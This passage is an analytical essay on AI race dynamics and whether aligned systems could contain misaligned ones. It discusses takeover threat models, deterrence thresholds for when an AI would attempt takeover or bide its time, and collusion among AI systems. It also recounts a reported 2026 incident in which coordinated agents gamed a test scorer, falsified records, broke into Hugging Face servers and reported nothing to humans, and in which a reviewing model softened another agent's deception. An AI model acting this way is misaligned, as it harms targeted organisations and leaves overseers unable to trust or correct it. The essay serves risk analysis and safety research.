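Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough, because one company that refuses to cooperate could put the public in danger. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the laws he wants for frontier companies, which would require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators with employee-level access. A regulator could block a model's training or release if its safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

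OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered on the same day with a proposal to limit how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by how accurately a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparisons hard. UA.News observes that the proposal also doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. A private agreement to slow down might be illegal, since competition law may treat it as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress about this.

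A law could remove much of the conflict between staying and racing. In the earlier example, suppose that aligned systems cut misaligned rivals' chance of taking over from 50% to 40%. The careful developer should then leave, because the risk of takeover is 17% if it stays and 15% if it leaves. But if a law for all developers cut the rivals' chance of building misaligned systems from 36% to 20%, the risk if the careful developer stayed would fall to 11%. This assumes that the law binds the least careful companies.

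David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford to comply and start-ups can't. Amodei wants to exempt smaller companies but has not said which ones would qualify. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) adds that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. The same article found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

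### The case for a national lead

Governments use a similar argument, with another country as the dangerous rival. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Supporters of such a race fear that a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage by building AGI first. Amodei, who shares part of this concern, thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not get there first. So he would combine slower development at home with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres.

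A lead reduces the risk of misalignment only if the leading country uses some of it for safety. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. A six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, or about an eighth of a twelve-month one. Two waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would use up four to six months if each delayed the next model by its full length, though in practice developers could keep working with older models. Without an agreement with China, the United States could not often slow down this much and stay ahead.

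Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in any country's interest. They think it would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear war more likely and technical safety research less likely to succeed. They also expect the winner to gain less than supporters of racing claim. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could keep a rival from dominating and would be much less risky than racing. This last claim matters most to a government that believes it must choose between racing and losing, because if cooperation fails, racing could still be the less bad option, even if it is as dangerous as they think.

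*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which the two wrote with Matthew Rendall in 2026, distinguishes three dangers for a country that races: it may lose anyway, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. War could become more likely because AI is harder to count than missiles, so two countries might both expect to win. If one country's AI seemed to be improving itself rapidly, the other might attack its data centres before the gap became too large. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make such an attack less likely. They also cite the view that spies could make any lead short-lived.

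They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States might create the competition it is trying to win, which would greatly weaken the argument for staying ahead. In the earlier example, suppose the rival has only a 10% chance of building a misaligned system if left alone but a 30% chance if provoked. Leaving the frontier then gives a 5% risk of takeover. Staying would be safer only if aligned systems cut the misaligned system's chance of taking over from 50% to below 7%. This estimate depends heavily on what China would do if left alone, and governments are unlikely to agree about that.

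### Whether an aligned system stays aligned under pressure

Rendall and colleagues also warn that an aligned AI system may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. They do not explain how this would happen, but their surrounding argument suggests one route. Countries that do not put power first may lose influence to those that do, and a government that is losing influence might remove restrictions from its AI system or retrain it to be more ruthless.

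Conflict could also change a system's behaviour without any retraining. Alignment in the practical sense depends on the inputs a system receives, and a cyberwar would produce many that its developers never tested. The enemy would choose some of them in order to manipulate the system. A system that was aligned when answering customers' questions might not be when fighting another AI for control of a data centre.

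In the original example, where rivals have a 36% chance of building misaligned systems, staying helps if an aligned system can bring those systems' chance of taking over below 35%. Now suppose that an aligned system facing misaligned rivals has a 10% chance of becoming misaligned itself, with the same 60% chance of takeover if it does. Staying then helps only if the system brings the rivals' chance of taking over below 32% in the cases where it remains aligned. If its chance of becoming misaligned is 30%, the threshold falls to 24%.

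## Can aligned systems hold misaligned ones in check?

Whether careful developers should stay at the frontier depends on how much their aligned systems can lower the chance that misaligned rivals take over. One simple argument is that aligned systems can lower it a great deal if they control most of the world's resources, because they can do whatever a smaller misaligned group does to gain power.

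### A majority can copy a minority

Jessica Taylor proves a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide one unit of something valuable among the players. The rules treat everyone alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. The division may also depend on a fact nobody knows in advance, such as which of several technologies will work.

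Suppose misaligned systems control one player out of 100. The other 99 can each choose an action by the same method as the misaligned player. Since the rules favour nobody, all 100 players can expect the same share, and the misaligned one can expect only 1%. More generally, if the minority makes up 1/k of the players, the majority can split into k − 1 groups of the minority's size, all using its method. That makes k groups with equal expected shares, so

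minority's expected share ≤ 1/k,

whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

The guarantee is weaker for a small majority. A coalition with 65% of the players can form only one group as large as the other 35%, with 30% left over, so the theorem guarantees it only half the total. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that no better general guarantee is possible, because in some games a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players cannot secure more than half.

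In other games a majority can do much better than by copying. Suppose everyone names a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will take at least 99% of the prize on average. But it has to keep the number secret, and Taylor notes that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round. Copying avoids this problem because the 99 groups don't need to share a secret.

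The majority needs to know the minority's strategy, and in the real world a good move depends on the circumstances of whoever makes it. A company that owns a port cannot make the same moves as one that owns a mine. The port owner would have to copy how the mine owner turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor leaves open how to do that.

Christiano built on this argument in 2019 with his strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", which is influence people can use later for whatever they turn out to want. The name comes from game theory, but an aligned system doesn't need to observe the misaligned one. It only has to be as good at finding ways to gain influence. If a misaligned system could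 get rich by trading shares, an aligned system could make similar trades and deposit the profits in a different bank account.

### Where copying fails

Christiano treats the assumption as a good enough approximation to start from, though he does not think it is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail.

| What could go wrong | Why the majority may be unable to copy | How much it worries Christiano |
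|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | A clever AI is no use to people who can't give it their goals | The most important failure |
| Changing values | Later generations may want different things | Not much |
| Institutions | Companies and governments may develop aims of their own | A real problem, but less than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | A plague kills people and leaves software unharmed | Extreme protection is possible and almost certainly won't be necessary |
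| Manipulation | Changing what people want changes what their AI does | Perhaps worse than physical fragility, since isolation costs more |
| Uneven persuasion | Some values are easier to sell than others | More than fragility, since it matters before AI is powerful |
| Threats | A minority may threaten to destroy what the majority values | Could be a big problem |
| Recklessness | Some systems may not mind risking the whole world | Not much |
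| Coordination | Systems with simple, explicit goals may strike deals more easily | Not much |
| Simulations | Influence over simulated worlds might matter too | No obvious failure |
| Other spending | People also care about the present | Probably not much, but he is unsure |

Several of these failures arise because people need air, food and time to work out what they want, and AI systems do not. A misaligned system could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on, and people could not make the same threat in return. They could instead threaten its power stations and chip factories, and Christiano allows that machines' dependence on such things may be the greater weakness. But aligned systems would probably depend on the same power stations, so attacking the stations would hurt both sides.

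A minority can also gain from caring less about destruction. If 1% of the world's powerful agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, the other 99% can't usefully make the same threat. And a minority that cares only about the future can put more of its resources into it. Suppose misaligned systems hold 1% of the world's resources and devote all of it to future influence, while people devote a tenth of their 99%. The misaligned systems' share of the resources competing for the future is then

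1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

Critics think Christiano gives too little weight to how much easier it is to destroy than to protect. One argues that, with current technology, a group with a quarter of one percent of the world's resources would have a high chance of wiping out everyone else in a single strike. The victims could not copy the plan afterwards. One reply is that Christiano's assumption requires only that the majority had an equally good strategy from the start, such as destroying the misaligned system first. But to do that, people would have to know that the system existed and what it was planning, while the system could easily find them. Secrecy can therefore give the minority an option that the majority lacks, even if both have the same weapons.

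The majority may also be unable to match plans it doesn't understand. A person playing chess against a much stronger program may notice that the program's pieces are getting better squares, but can keep up only by letting another program choose every move. People with aligned systems might likewise have to let those systems make long-term plans that no human can follow. Christiano expects an aligned system to pursue whatever resources its rivals find useful, as long as its user appreciates why they matter. That would help, but the user would have to trust the system a lot, and a system that waits for approval at each step will be slower than a misaligned one that doesn't.

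### The alignment tax as a difference in growth

Aligned systems can lose even a large majority if misaligned ones grow faster. In the earlier calculation, a reckless developer with a tenth of the computing power caught up with everyone else in four to twelve years. The same method can be used to estimate how long a 99% majority would last.

Suppose aligned systems start with 99% of AI resources and grow at a continuous rate of g a year, while misaligned ones grow at g + d. The extra rate d is what the alignment tax costs the aligned side in growth. After t years, the ratio of aligned to misaligned resources is

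99 × e^(−dt).

The two sides are equal when this ratio is 1, which happens when

t = ln 99 / d ≈ 4.6 / d.

This takes about 46 years if the two sides' growth rates differ by 10 percentage points, and about 9 years if they differ by 50. The absolute growth rates don't affect these times. A misaligned minority might become dangerous well before it reaches half.

| Misaligned share of resources | Years to reach it, growing 10 points faster | Years to reach it, growing 50 points faster |
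|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 25% | 35 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 46 | 9.2 |

Some alignment taxes reduce aligned systems' advantage without slowing their growth. If monitoring permanently takes up a fifth of their computing power but they still grow as fast as their rivals, their effective advantage falls from 99 to 1 to about 79 to 1 and stays there. OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly has an overhead of about this size. But if that computing power would otherwise have been used to build better AI, the same overhead could also slow growth, and their advantage would then keep shrinking.

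The calculation also assumes d stays constant. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described the alternatives in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the balance of power stays the same. If growth itself accelerates, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred, because the first to make it may find all the other improvements before anyone else can react. Such a jump could favour either side, but a 99% majority would have much more computing power to search for it.

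Christiano's main reply is that the majority can stop the minority without having to outgrow it. Governments could seize the minority's hardware or forbid companies to trade with it. If misaligned systems grow 10 percentage points faster, people have more than two decades before the misaligned share reaches a tenth. If the difference is 50 points, they have less than five years, which is not long for governments to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

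The aligned systems would also have to know which resources belong to which side. Misaligned systems can behave well for years, so some of the 99% of resources counted as aligned may belong to misaligned systems. If undetected misaligned systems control 9 of those 99 points, the true starting ratio is 90 to 10, and the two sides become equal after 22 years instead of 46, or after 4.4 years instead of 9. The majority would also find it hard to act against systems it thought were aligned.

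### Are states and companies a good comparison?

People already live among powerful agents that do not share their aims, and competition usually stops any one of them from taking over. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's argument, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) says competition would probably restrain AI systems too. He describes China as an agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and considers its aims badly misaligned. He worries about China but expects competition to keep it in check. Amazon is also enormously powerful and does not aim at the general good, yet society more or less directs it towards useful ends.

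He expects a misaligned APS system to meet plenty of opposition. Specialised AI systems would defend computer networks, and people could order other systems to fight the misaligned one. The navy could stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy data centres. He doubts that one AI could persuade every rival power to put very similar systems in charge of its armed forces. He worries about two exceptions, a sudden leap by one system and many systems deceiving people for years in a correlated way.

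Aschenbrenner therefore gives the disempowerment premise a probability of 20% instead of Carlsmith's 40%. If Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, this halves the probability of takeover from 5.4% to 2.7%. However, Aschenbrenner mostly leaves out disempowerment by systems that are only subtly misaligned.

Carlsmith answered him in the same document, arguing, as he did with his chimpanzee comparison, that rivalry among misaligned systems need not protect people. He imagines several very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched and hold each other in check, but humans and the institutions that serve them can't compete with any of these systems. People would lose power, and the systems would fill the future with clicks. Carlsmith says the outcome depends on whether humans, with a realistic level of coordination, and the tools they control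 remain competitive.

Aschenbrenner's examples of Amazon and China show that a stable balance does not require shared values, but they cannot show that people would keep up with AI systems that think much better and faster. This is a serious problem for the comparison with companies. Amazon needs human workers and customers, and the judges and regulators who restrain it are about as clever as its managers. China faces other states with comparable weapons.

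Carlsmith distinguishes two cases in which people might stay competitive:

- **A. They have competitive aligned systems.** People can build aligned APS systems that match the misaligned ones.
- **B. They have only other advantages.** People can't build such systems, but they have weaker AI tools, good cybersecurity, control over computing power and existing armies. They may also get useful work out of misaligned systems.

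He thinks case A would be excellent if people could achieve it, but the alignment tax might be too high. He calls case B "a temporary fix if it works at all", assuming capabilities keep rising and people neither achieve case A nor manage an unlikely degree of coordination. He and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how much case B is worth.

A mixed world could fit either case. If developers can align only weak systems, or can align strong ones only by restricting them so heavily that they fall behind, people have some aligned AI but are still in case B. In the growth calculation, the 99% majority starts in something like case A, and a large enough alignment tax would move it towards case B.

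Carlsmith doubts that the advantages in case B are as reliable as Aschenbrenner thinks. Once trained, a misaligned system might need only a small share of the world's computers to build a biological weapon. It could also buy or steal more computers, hide its data centres, or work for a government that protects it. Ordering one misaligned system to fight another is risky too, because people would be tempted to give the first more resources and freedom to make sure it wins, and it might then use them for its own purposes.

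Aschenbrenner also expects governments to be cautious after an early disaster. He cites the United States pausing a Covid vaccine because of extremely rare side effects, and the fact that no country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines sooner. Carlsmith thinks this tendency helps, but notes that people also carry out gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He adds that a system whose takeover attempt failed would have to be frightening enough to make the whole world stop a very profitable industry, but not powerful enough to succeed, and few systems may fall in that range.

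A temporary fix could still be enough if people used the time to reach case A. Suppose they need five years to develop competitive aligned systems. If their other advantages have a 10% chance of failing each year, they have a 59% chance of getting there in time, but only a 17% chance if the yearly risk is 30%. Carlsmith agrees that early, less dangerous systems could help people find better alignment methods, and regards this as one of the main ways things could go well.

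### Deterrence

Defenders can reduce the risk of takeover without fighting. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out what a system would weigh before trying to take over, assuming it plans, cares about outcomes and looks far enough ahead. It would compare its best takeover plan with its best alternative, such as continuing to do its job. Carlsmith lists five factors: how much it values the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be without taking over.

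In symbols, let S be the value it places on success, after subtracting anything it dislikes about the means. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, B the value of the best alternative, and p its estimated chance of success. It attempts a takeover if

pS + (1 − p)F > B,

which, as long as success is better than failure, is the same as

p > (B − F) / (S − F).

If a misaligned system values a successful takeover at 100, cooperation at 40 and a failed attempt at 0, it will attempt a takeover when it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. The threshold rises to 50% if its developers would delete it after a failed attempt and it values that outcome at −20. It rises to 67% if people also treat cooperative systems better, so that cooperation is worth 60.

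Aligned systems that watch for attacks lower p, the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed. This reduces both the number of attempts and the proportion that succeed. Suppose we know nothing about the threshold p must reach before a misaligned system tries, and so treat every value between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Then the chance that the system tries is p, and the chance that it tries and succeeds is p². If defenders cut its chance of success from 60% to 30%, the risk of takeover falls from 36% to 9%. If they had no effect on whether it tried, the risk would only halve.

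Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover assumes that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. A system that wants to make a single paperclip might then take over the world just to check that it had made one. But if the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the paperclip destroyed, takeover would be much less attractive. When only a few routes are open, it is also easier to block them by training the system not to lie or harm people.

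Deterrence works badly on a system with little to lose. If a system expects its developers to replace it with one that has different goals, the value it places on not attempting a takeover (B) may be close to the value it places on a failed attempt (F), and even a small chance of success is worth taking. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects cooperation to be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its goals would have so little in common with ours. Another thinks cooperation could be worth a lot. A system that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy them, while a violent takeover would be risky and use up resources. Other AI systems would also fight back, including misaligned ones whose plans the takeover threatened.

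Deterrence also depends on the system's own estimate of p, so strong defences deter it only if it knows about them. An overconfident system may attack anyway, and although it would probably lose, it would do some damage first.

A deterred system may also wait. If it will attack once its chance of success reaches 50%, and that chance is 20% now and rises by 5 points a year, it will behave well for six years and then attack. In the meantime, it can choose work that looks harmless but slowly improves its chances. A system whose resources are growing faster than its opponents' has an especially good reason to wait.

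Waiting is risky for the system too, because its developers may retire it, discover its real goals or use the time to improve their defences. Carlsmith thinks systems at this stage could be extremely useful while a takeover is still too risky for them to attempt, because people could have them work on alignment research and cybersecurity. But deterrence has to hold until people replace or realign those systems, or find a way to keep them permanently weaker than their opponents.

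### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

Both copying and deterrence depend on how much each side can achieve with a given amount of effort. In biology, many people assume that the attacker has an overwhelming advantage. In one version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons that spread quietly. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI in this story gains astonishing powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

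He gives some rough figures. Better air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant detection by three and a stronger immune system by 1.5. Together that is a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one, on average, and outbreaks would die out. This assumes that nearly everyone has all three protections and that none makes another less useful. An intelligent attacker would also design a disease to get around the protections. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could still deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He does not claim that people would come through such an attack unharmed.

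These defences would work only if the AI did not already control local police and security forces, could not disable everyone's computers at once, and had not persuaded people that defending themselves was unnecessary. Buterin thinks all three conditions are achievable. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have AI systems on their own devices that are loyal to them and can warn them of manipulation. Protecting politicians, officials and programmers first would be easier than protecting everyone, and might be enough in the short term.

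Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts. An attacker who alone has a superhuman tool for finding bugs will find many, but developers with similar tools can find them before releasing the software. He expects critical software to become very secure eventually, though less important programs may stay full of bugs because companies would rather add features. Part of his evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool. This is weak support for such a strong claim, because the trend depends on top-quality security methods and many important organisations still run old software.

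Separating software into isolated layers could also help defenders. Suppose an attacker must get through three layers and has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. If the layers are independent, the attack succeeds only 0.1% of the time. AI that helped the attacker raise the 10% to 30% would increase this to 2.7%, while AI that helped the defender cut it to 5% would reduce it to about 0.01%. Fairly small changes in the attacker's chance at each layer therefore matter a lot. But a single flaw in something all three layers share, such as the chip they run on, could let the attacker through all of them.

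In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that AI agents can already attack real organisations. Another incident that year showed that defence can work, when a human maintainer refused malicious code from AISI's agent. But neither case is much evidence about the long-run balance between attack and defence. AISI, for example, did not set up an equally capable AI defender to stop its agent. A fairer test would give attackers and defenders the same model and the same time, then count how often the attackers still got in. It would also have to allow for the days or months organisations take to install a fix after somebody finds a flaw.

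### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack. But he thinks aligned systems six months behind the leader would probably lose during a very rapid takeoff, because the stronger AI could think of an attack they had not considered or sabotage their work. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the frontier. Even then, he expects the alignment tax to put a company that accepts it more than three months behind.

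Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that a six-month lead seems fine, because building factories and robots takes years, however clever the AI is. He added that Buterin's argument should make us happier about a world where one company solves alignment and the others don't. They disagree partly about what limits a takeover. A six-month lead could be decisive if the attack needs only software, but not if the attacker first has to build an industry that others can see.

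Both possibilities assume that someone has an aligned system and uses it for defence. In the same discussion, Abram Demski points out that in the *AI 2027* scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so people would be asking the attackers to design their protection. The AIs could produce poor versions of whatever would stop them. Davidson suggests asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences and comparing its list with one from human experts, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo thinks people would rarely agree on what the omission meant, just as outsiders can't agree on whether an AI company that neglects some worthwhile reform is acting in bad faith.

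Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI, doubts that anyone will build the defences in time. He argues that people knew chatbots could encourage delusions, but nobody had built an AI to talk users out of them. Governments did not shut down gain-of-function research even after Covid-19. His examples are a good reason to discount Buterin's estimates of what people could do, although they do not show that defence is impossible.

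Buterin says defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough that others can keep up. He would rather make people and buildings harder to attack than rely on worldwide surveillance to find and stop every attacker, because a misaligned AI could take over the surveillance system and use it against people. Kokotajlo prefers this approach where it is possible, but notes that we deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. He thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AI systems to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones are not.

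### Bengio's network of defensive laboratories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observes in *How Rogue AIs May Arise* that knowing how to build safe AI would not by itself stop others from building dangerous systems. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposes a network of laboratories in many democracies whose only purpose would be to defend humanity against misaligned or malicious AI. They would be independent non-profits, though governments would provide most of their funding. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance, since that could start an arms race.

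The laboratories would share their discoveries. If one of them then accidentally produced a misaligned system, that system would face "several good AIs of at least equal capability" instead of becoming the dominant power. Bengio admits that nobody yet knows how to build AI that is guaranteed to be safe, so the defenders could also become dangerous.

As in the ten-developer example, adding laboratories helps only if the aligned systems can contain a misaligned one. If each of five laboratories has an independent 20% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 67%, but the chance that most do is only about 6%. Sharing discoveries weakens this protection because it makes the laboratories more likely to fail together.

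Bengio wants the laboratories to keep their defensive methods and any advances in capability secret, so that neither criminals nor a misaligned AI can design attacks around them. The defenders could then stay ahead of systems that others had built from published research. Buterin wants much of the defensive technology to be open, because cities, hospitals and individuals can't install protections they aren't allowed to see. The two plans could be partly combined. Secrecy makes sense for a method of detecting hidden AI agents, which is less useful once it is public, but an air filter can be open because it works just as well when an attacker knows its design.

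## Would misaligned systems combine, fight or bargain?

Aligned systems have an easier job if the misaligned ones also oppose each other. Replying to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith distinguishes three possibilities that are easy to confuse. Many systems may be misaligned for the same reason, such as nobody knowing how to align them. Many may deceive people, each for its own purposes. Some may actively work together, and only this third case is collusion.

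Carlsmith finds shared misalignment very plausible, and if it is widespread he also expects a lot of deception, but he does not assume that the systems coordinate it from the start. Aschenbrenner thinks a takeover would need that coordination, which would give people many chances to catch a system that made a mistake or changed sides. Carlsmith replies that AI systems could take much of their power gradually and without permission. One might copy itself onto the internet and quietly earn money, while another persuades a company to do what it wants. People might never correct either problem and instead tolerate both, as they do many others. Enough such cases could add up to a takeover even if the systems never communicated with each other.

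Some systems might not need to deceive anyone to gain power. Carlsmith imagines superintelligent chimpanzees who do excellent work when the incentives are right but really want food and entertainment. Some people would employ them despite knowing the risk, and the chimpanzees could gain a great deal of power just by being useful. Ruling out collusion would therefore close off one route to takeover but leave others open. Collusion is still an important route because it lets weak systems do together what none could do alone, and because systems that people use as guards can end up helping the systems they are supposed to guard against.

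### Why they might combine

Copies of one model have the simplest reason to cooperate. If a model's goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, every copy has that goal, and paperclips made by any copy advance it. But if each copy's goal is to own the paperclips itself, the copies are rivals, like two people who both want to be president.

Systems with different goals would have to make a deal to combine. Yudkowsky has argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about each other's code well enough to make reliable agreements, so that a group of rivals would act like a single agent. They could gain a lot by avoiding a fight. Suppose two equally strong systems could fight for control of the world, and the fight would destroy a fifth of everything worth having. Each could expect 40% of the original value from fighting and 50% from an equal split. People often fail to make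 such deals because neither side can prove that it will keep its word. Two AI systems might solve this by inspecting each other, or by jointly building a successor that pursues both their goals.

Misaligned systems also have a common opponent. If people discover one of them, they will probably start looking for others. A group could pool its knowledge to grow faster, and it could attack any system that refused to join.

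### Why they might not trust each other

It is hard for one AI system to inspect another. Most of what a modern system does depends on billions of numbers rather than readable code, and nobody can yet use those numbers to predict reliably whether it will keep its promises. The inspecting system would also have to check that the code it had seen was the code being run. And although a company has good reason to inspect its own AI closely, it has little reason to let a competitor's AI do so.

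A method that let AI systems verify each other's intentions might also help people verify them. How hard it is for AI systems to trust each other is therefore probably related to how hard alignment is, and a scenario in which trust is easy but oversight is impossible needs an explanation. One could be that the systems understand the evidence and people don't. People might also exploit the ordinary communication that misaligned systems use to coordinate. If the systems recruit each other by email, a human investigator can pose as a recruit.

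In *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, Eric Drexler (2022) argues that people can make collusion unlikely by using many systems with different information and tasks. Any of them might gain by exposing the rest, since this would remove competitors and earn people's trust. Carlsmith agrees that people should try to reward such informers, but he doubts this would protect people for long.

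Suppose each system that joins a conspiracy has an independent 1% chance of informing on it. A conspiracy of ten then has a 90% chance of staying secret, and a conspiracy of a hundred has a 37% chance. Aligned systems could supply some of these informers if the conspirators couldn't tell who was aligned, so a mixed world could make large conspiracies much riskier than small ones. But copies of one model may all make the same choice about informing, in which case adding more copies barely raises the chance that one will inform.

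### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

AI agents cooperated on a large scale during a security test at OpenAI. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

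OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read their names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

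The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag without breaking into anything. As METR understands it, they could have got a perfect score by just submitting the flags. They were good at sharing discoveries, but they also shared a false belief that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. That belief shaped most of their work, and hundreds of agents looked for ways to replace the target programs, falsify their own records or trick the scorer.

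The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials on the internet. The next day, it used a malicious dataset to make a Hugging Face server reveal private files, and another agent then ran its own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. The table shows the reasons METR identified for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

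| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

That leaves about 500 agents that used the message board but did not join the attack. Most of them were probably not there at the right time, because METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in. Before the attack, agents worked on many other projects. Some wrote scripts to send information about the scorer back to the board after the agents finished their own tasks. Others built easier versions of the target programs or tried to predict when their computers would reset.

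Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Coordinators looked for agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to try dangerous experiments. One agent agreed to end its run early despite having a very large budget, because it thought its chance of passing might already be close to zero. But the agent that had invented the reporting scripts deleted its own script at the last minute because it thought the script might make it fail. METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work, and only a few explicit trades.

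All this is good evidence that copies can work together without anyone planning it. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had similar tasks and a common obstacle. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some situations, according to one of its researchers. Its technical report on the incident says that the research model's training overlapped with agents' use of an earlier message board. The case is much weaker evidence on whether systems from rival companies would cooperate, or whether these agents would have worked together to gain lasting power over people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

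The agents also had trouble trusting each other's messages, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Within about an hour, agents were using digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. At least 19 adopted the system that day, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Systems with conflicting goals would most need to know whether others will keep their promises, and a signature can prove only who made a promise.

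### Refusing and reporting

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few changed their behaviour. METR describes one that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to data. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

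No agent told a human about the attack. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. Others took their concerns to the message board as if it were the proper authority. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none did would have been only about 0.1%. So either each agent's chance of reporting was much lower than 1%, or the agents' choices were strongly correlated.

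The agent that refused did nothing to stop the others. A system can be aligned and still stand by while others seek power. Developers who want aligned systems to inform on other systems will have to train them to report misconduct and give them an easy way to do it. This may be achievable, since in 2025 tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, models from both companies occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing without being told to. However, those models were reporting a company's misconduct, which is different from reporting a copy of themselves.

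The investigation provides some evidence about what happens when people directly ask a model about other agents' misconduct. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search it. It found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified records of their own actions, but it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious code change as a routine test, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. The model's leniency may come from poor judgement rather than loyalty, but either would make it less reliable at reporting on other agents.

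### Attacking before the next system arrives

If misaligned systems can't trust each other, they may fight. One online essay gives a simple model of such conflict, in which every misaligned system wants the whole world for itself. Each new system therefore threatens all the earlier ones, and even an updated version of the same program is an enemy if its developers have changed its goals.

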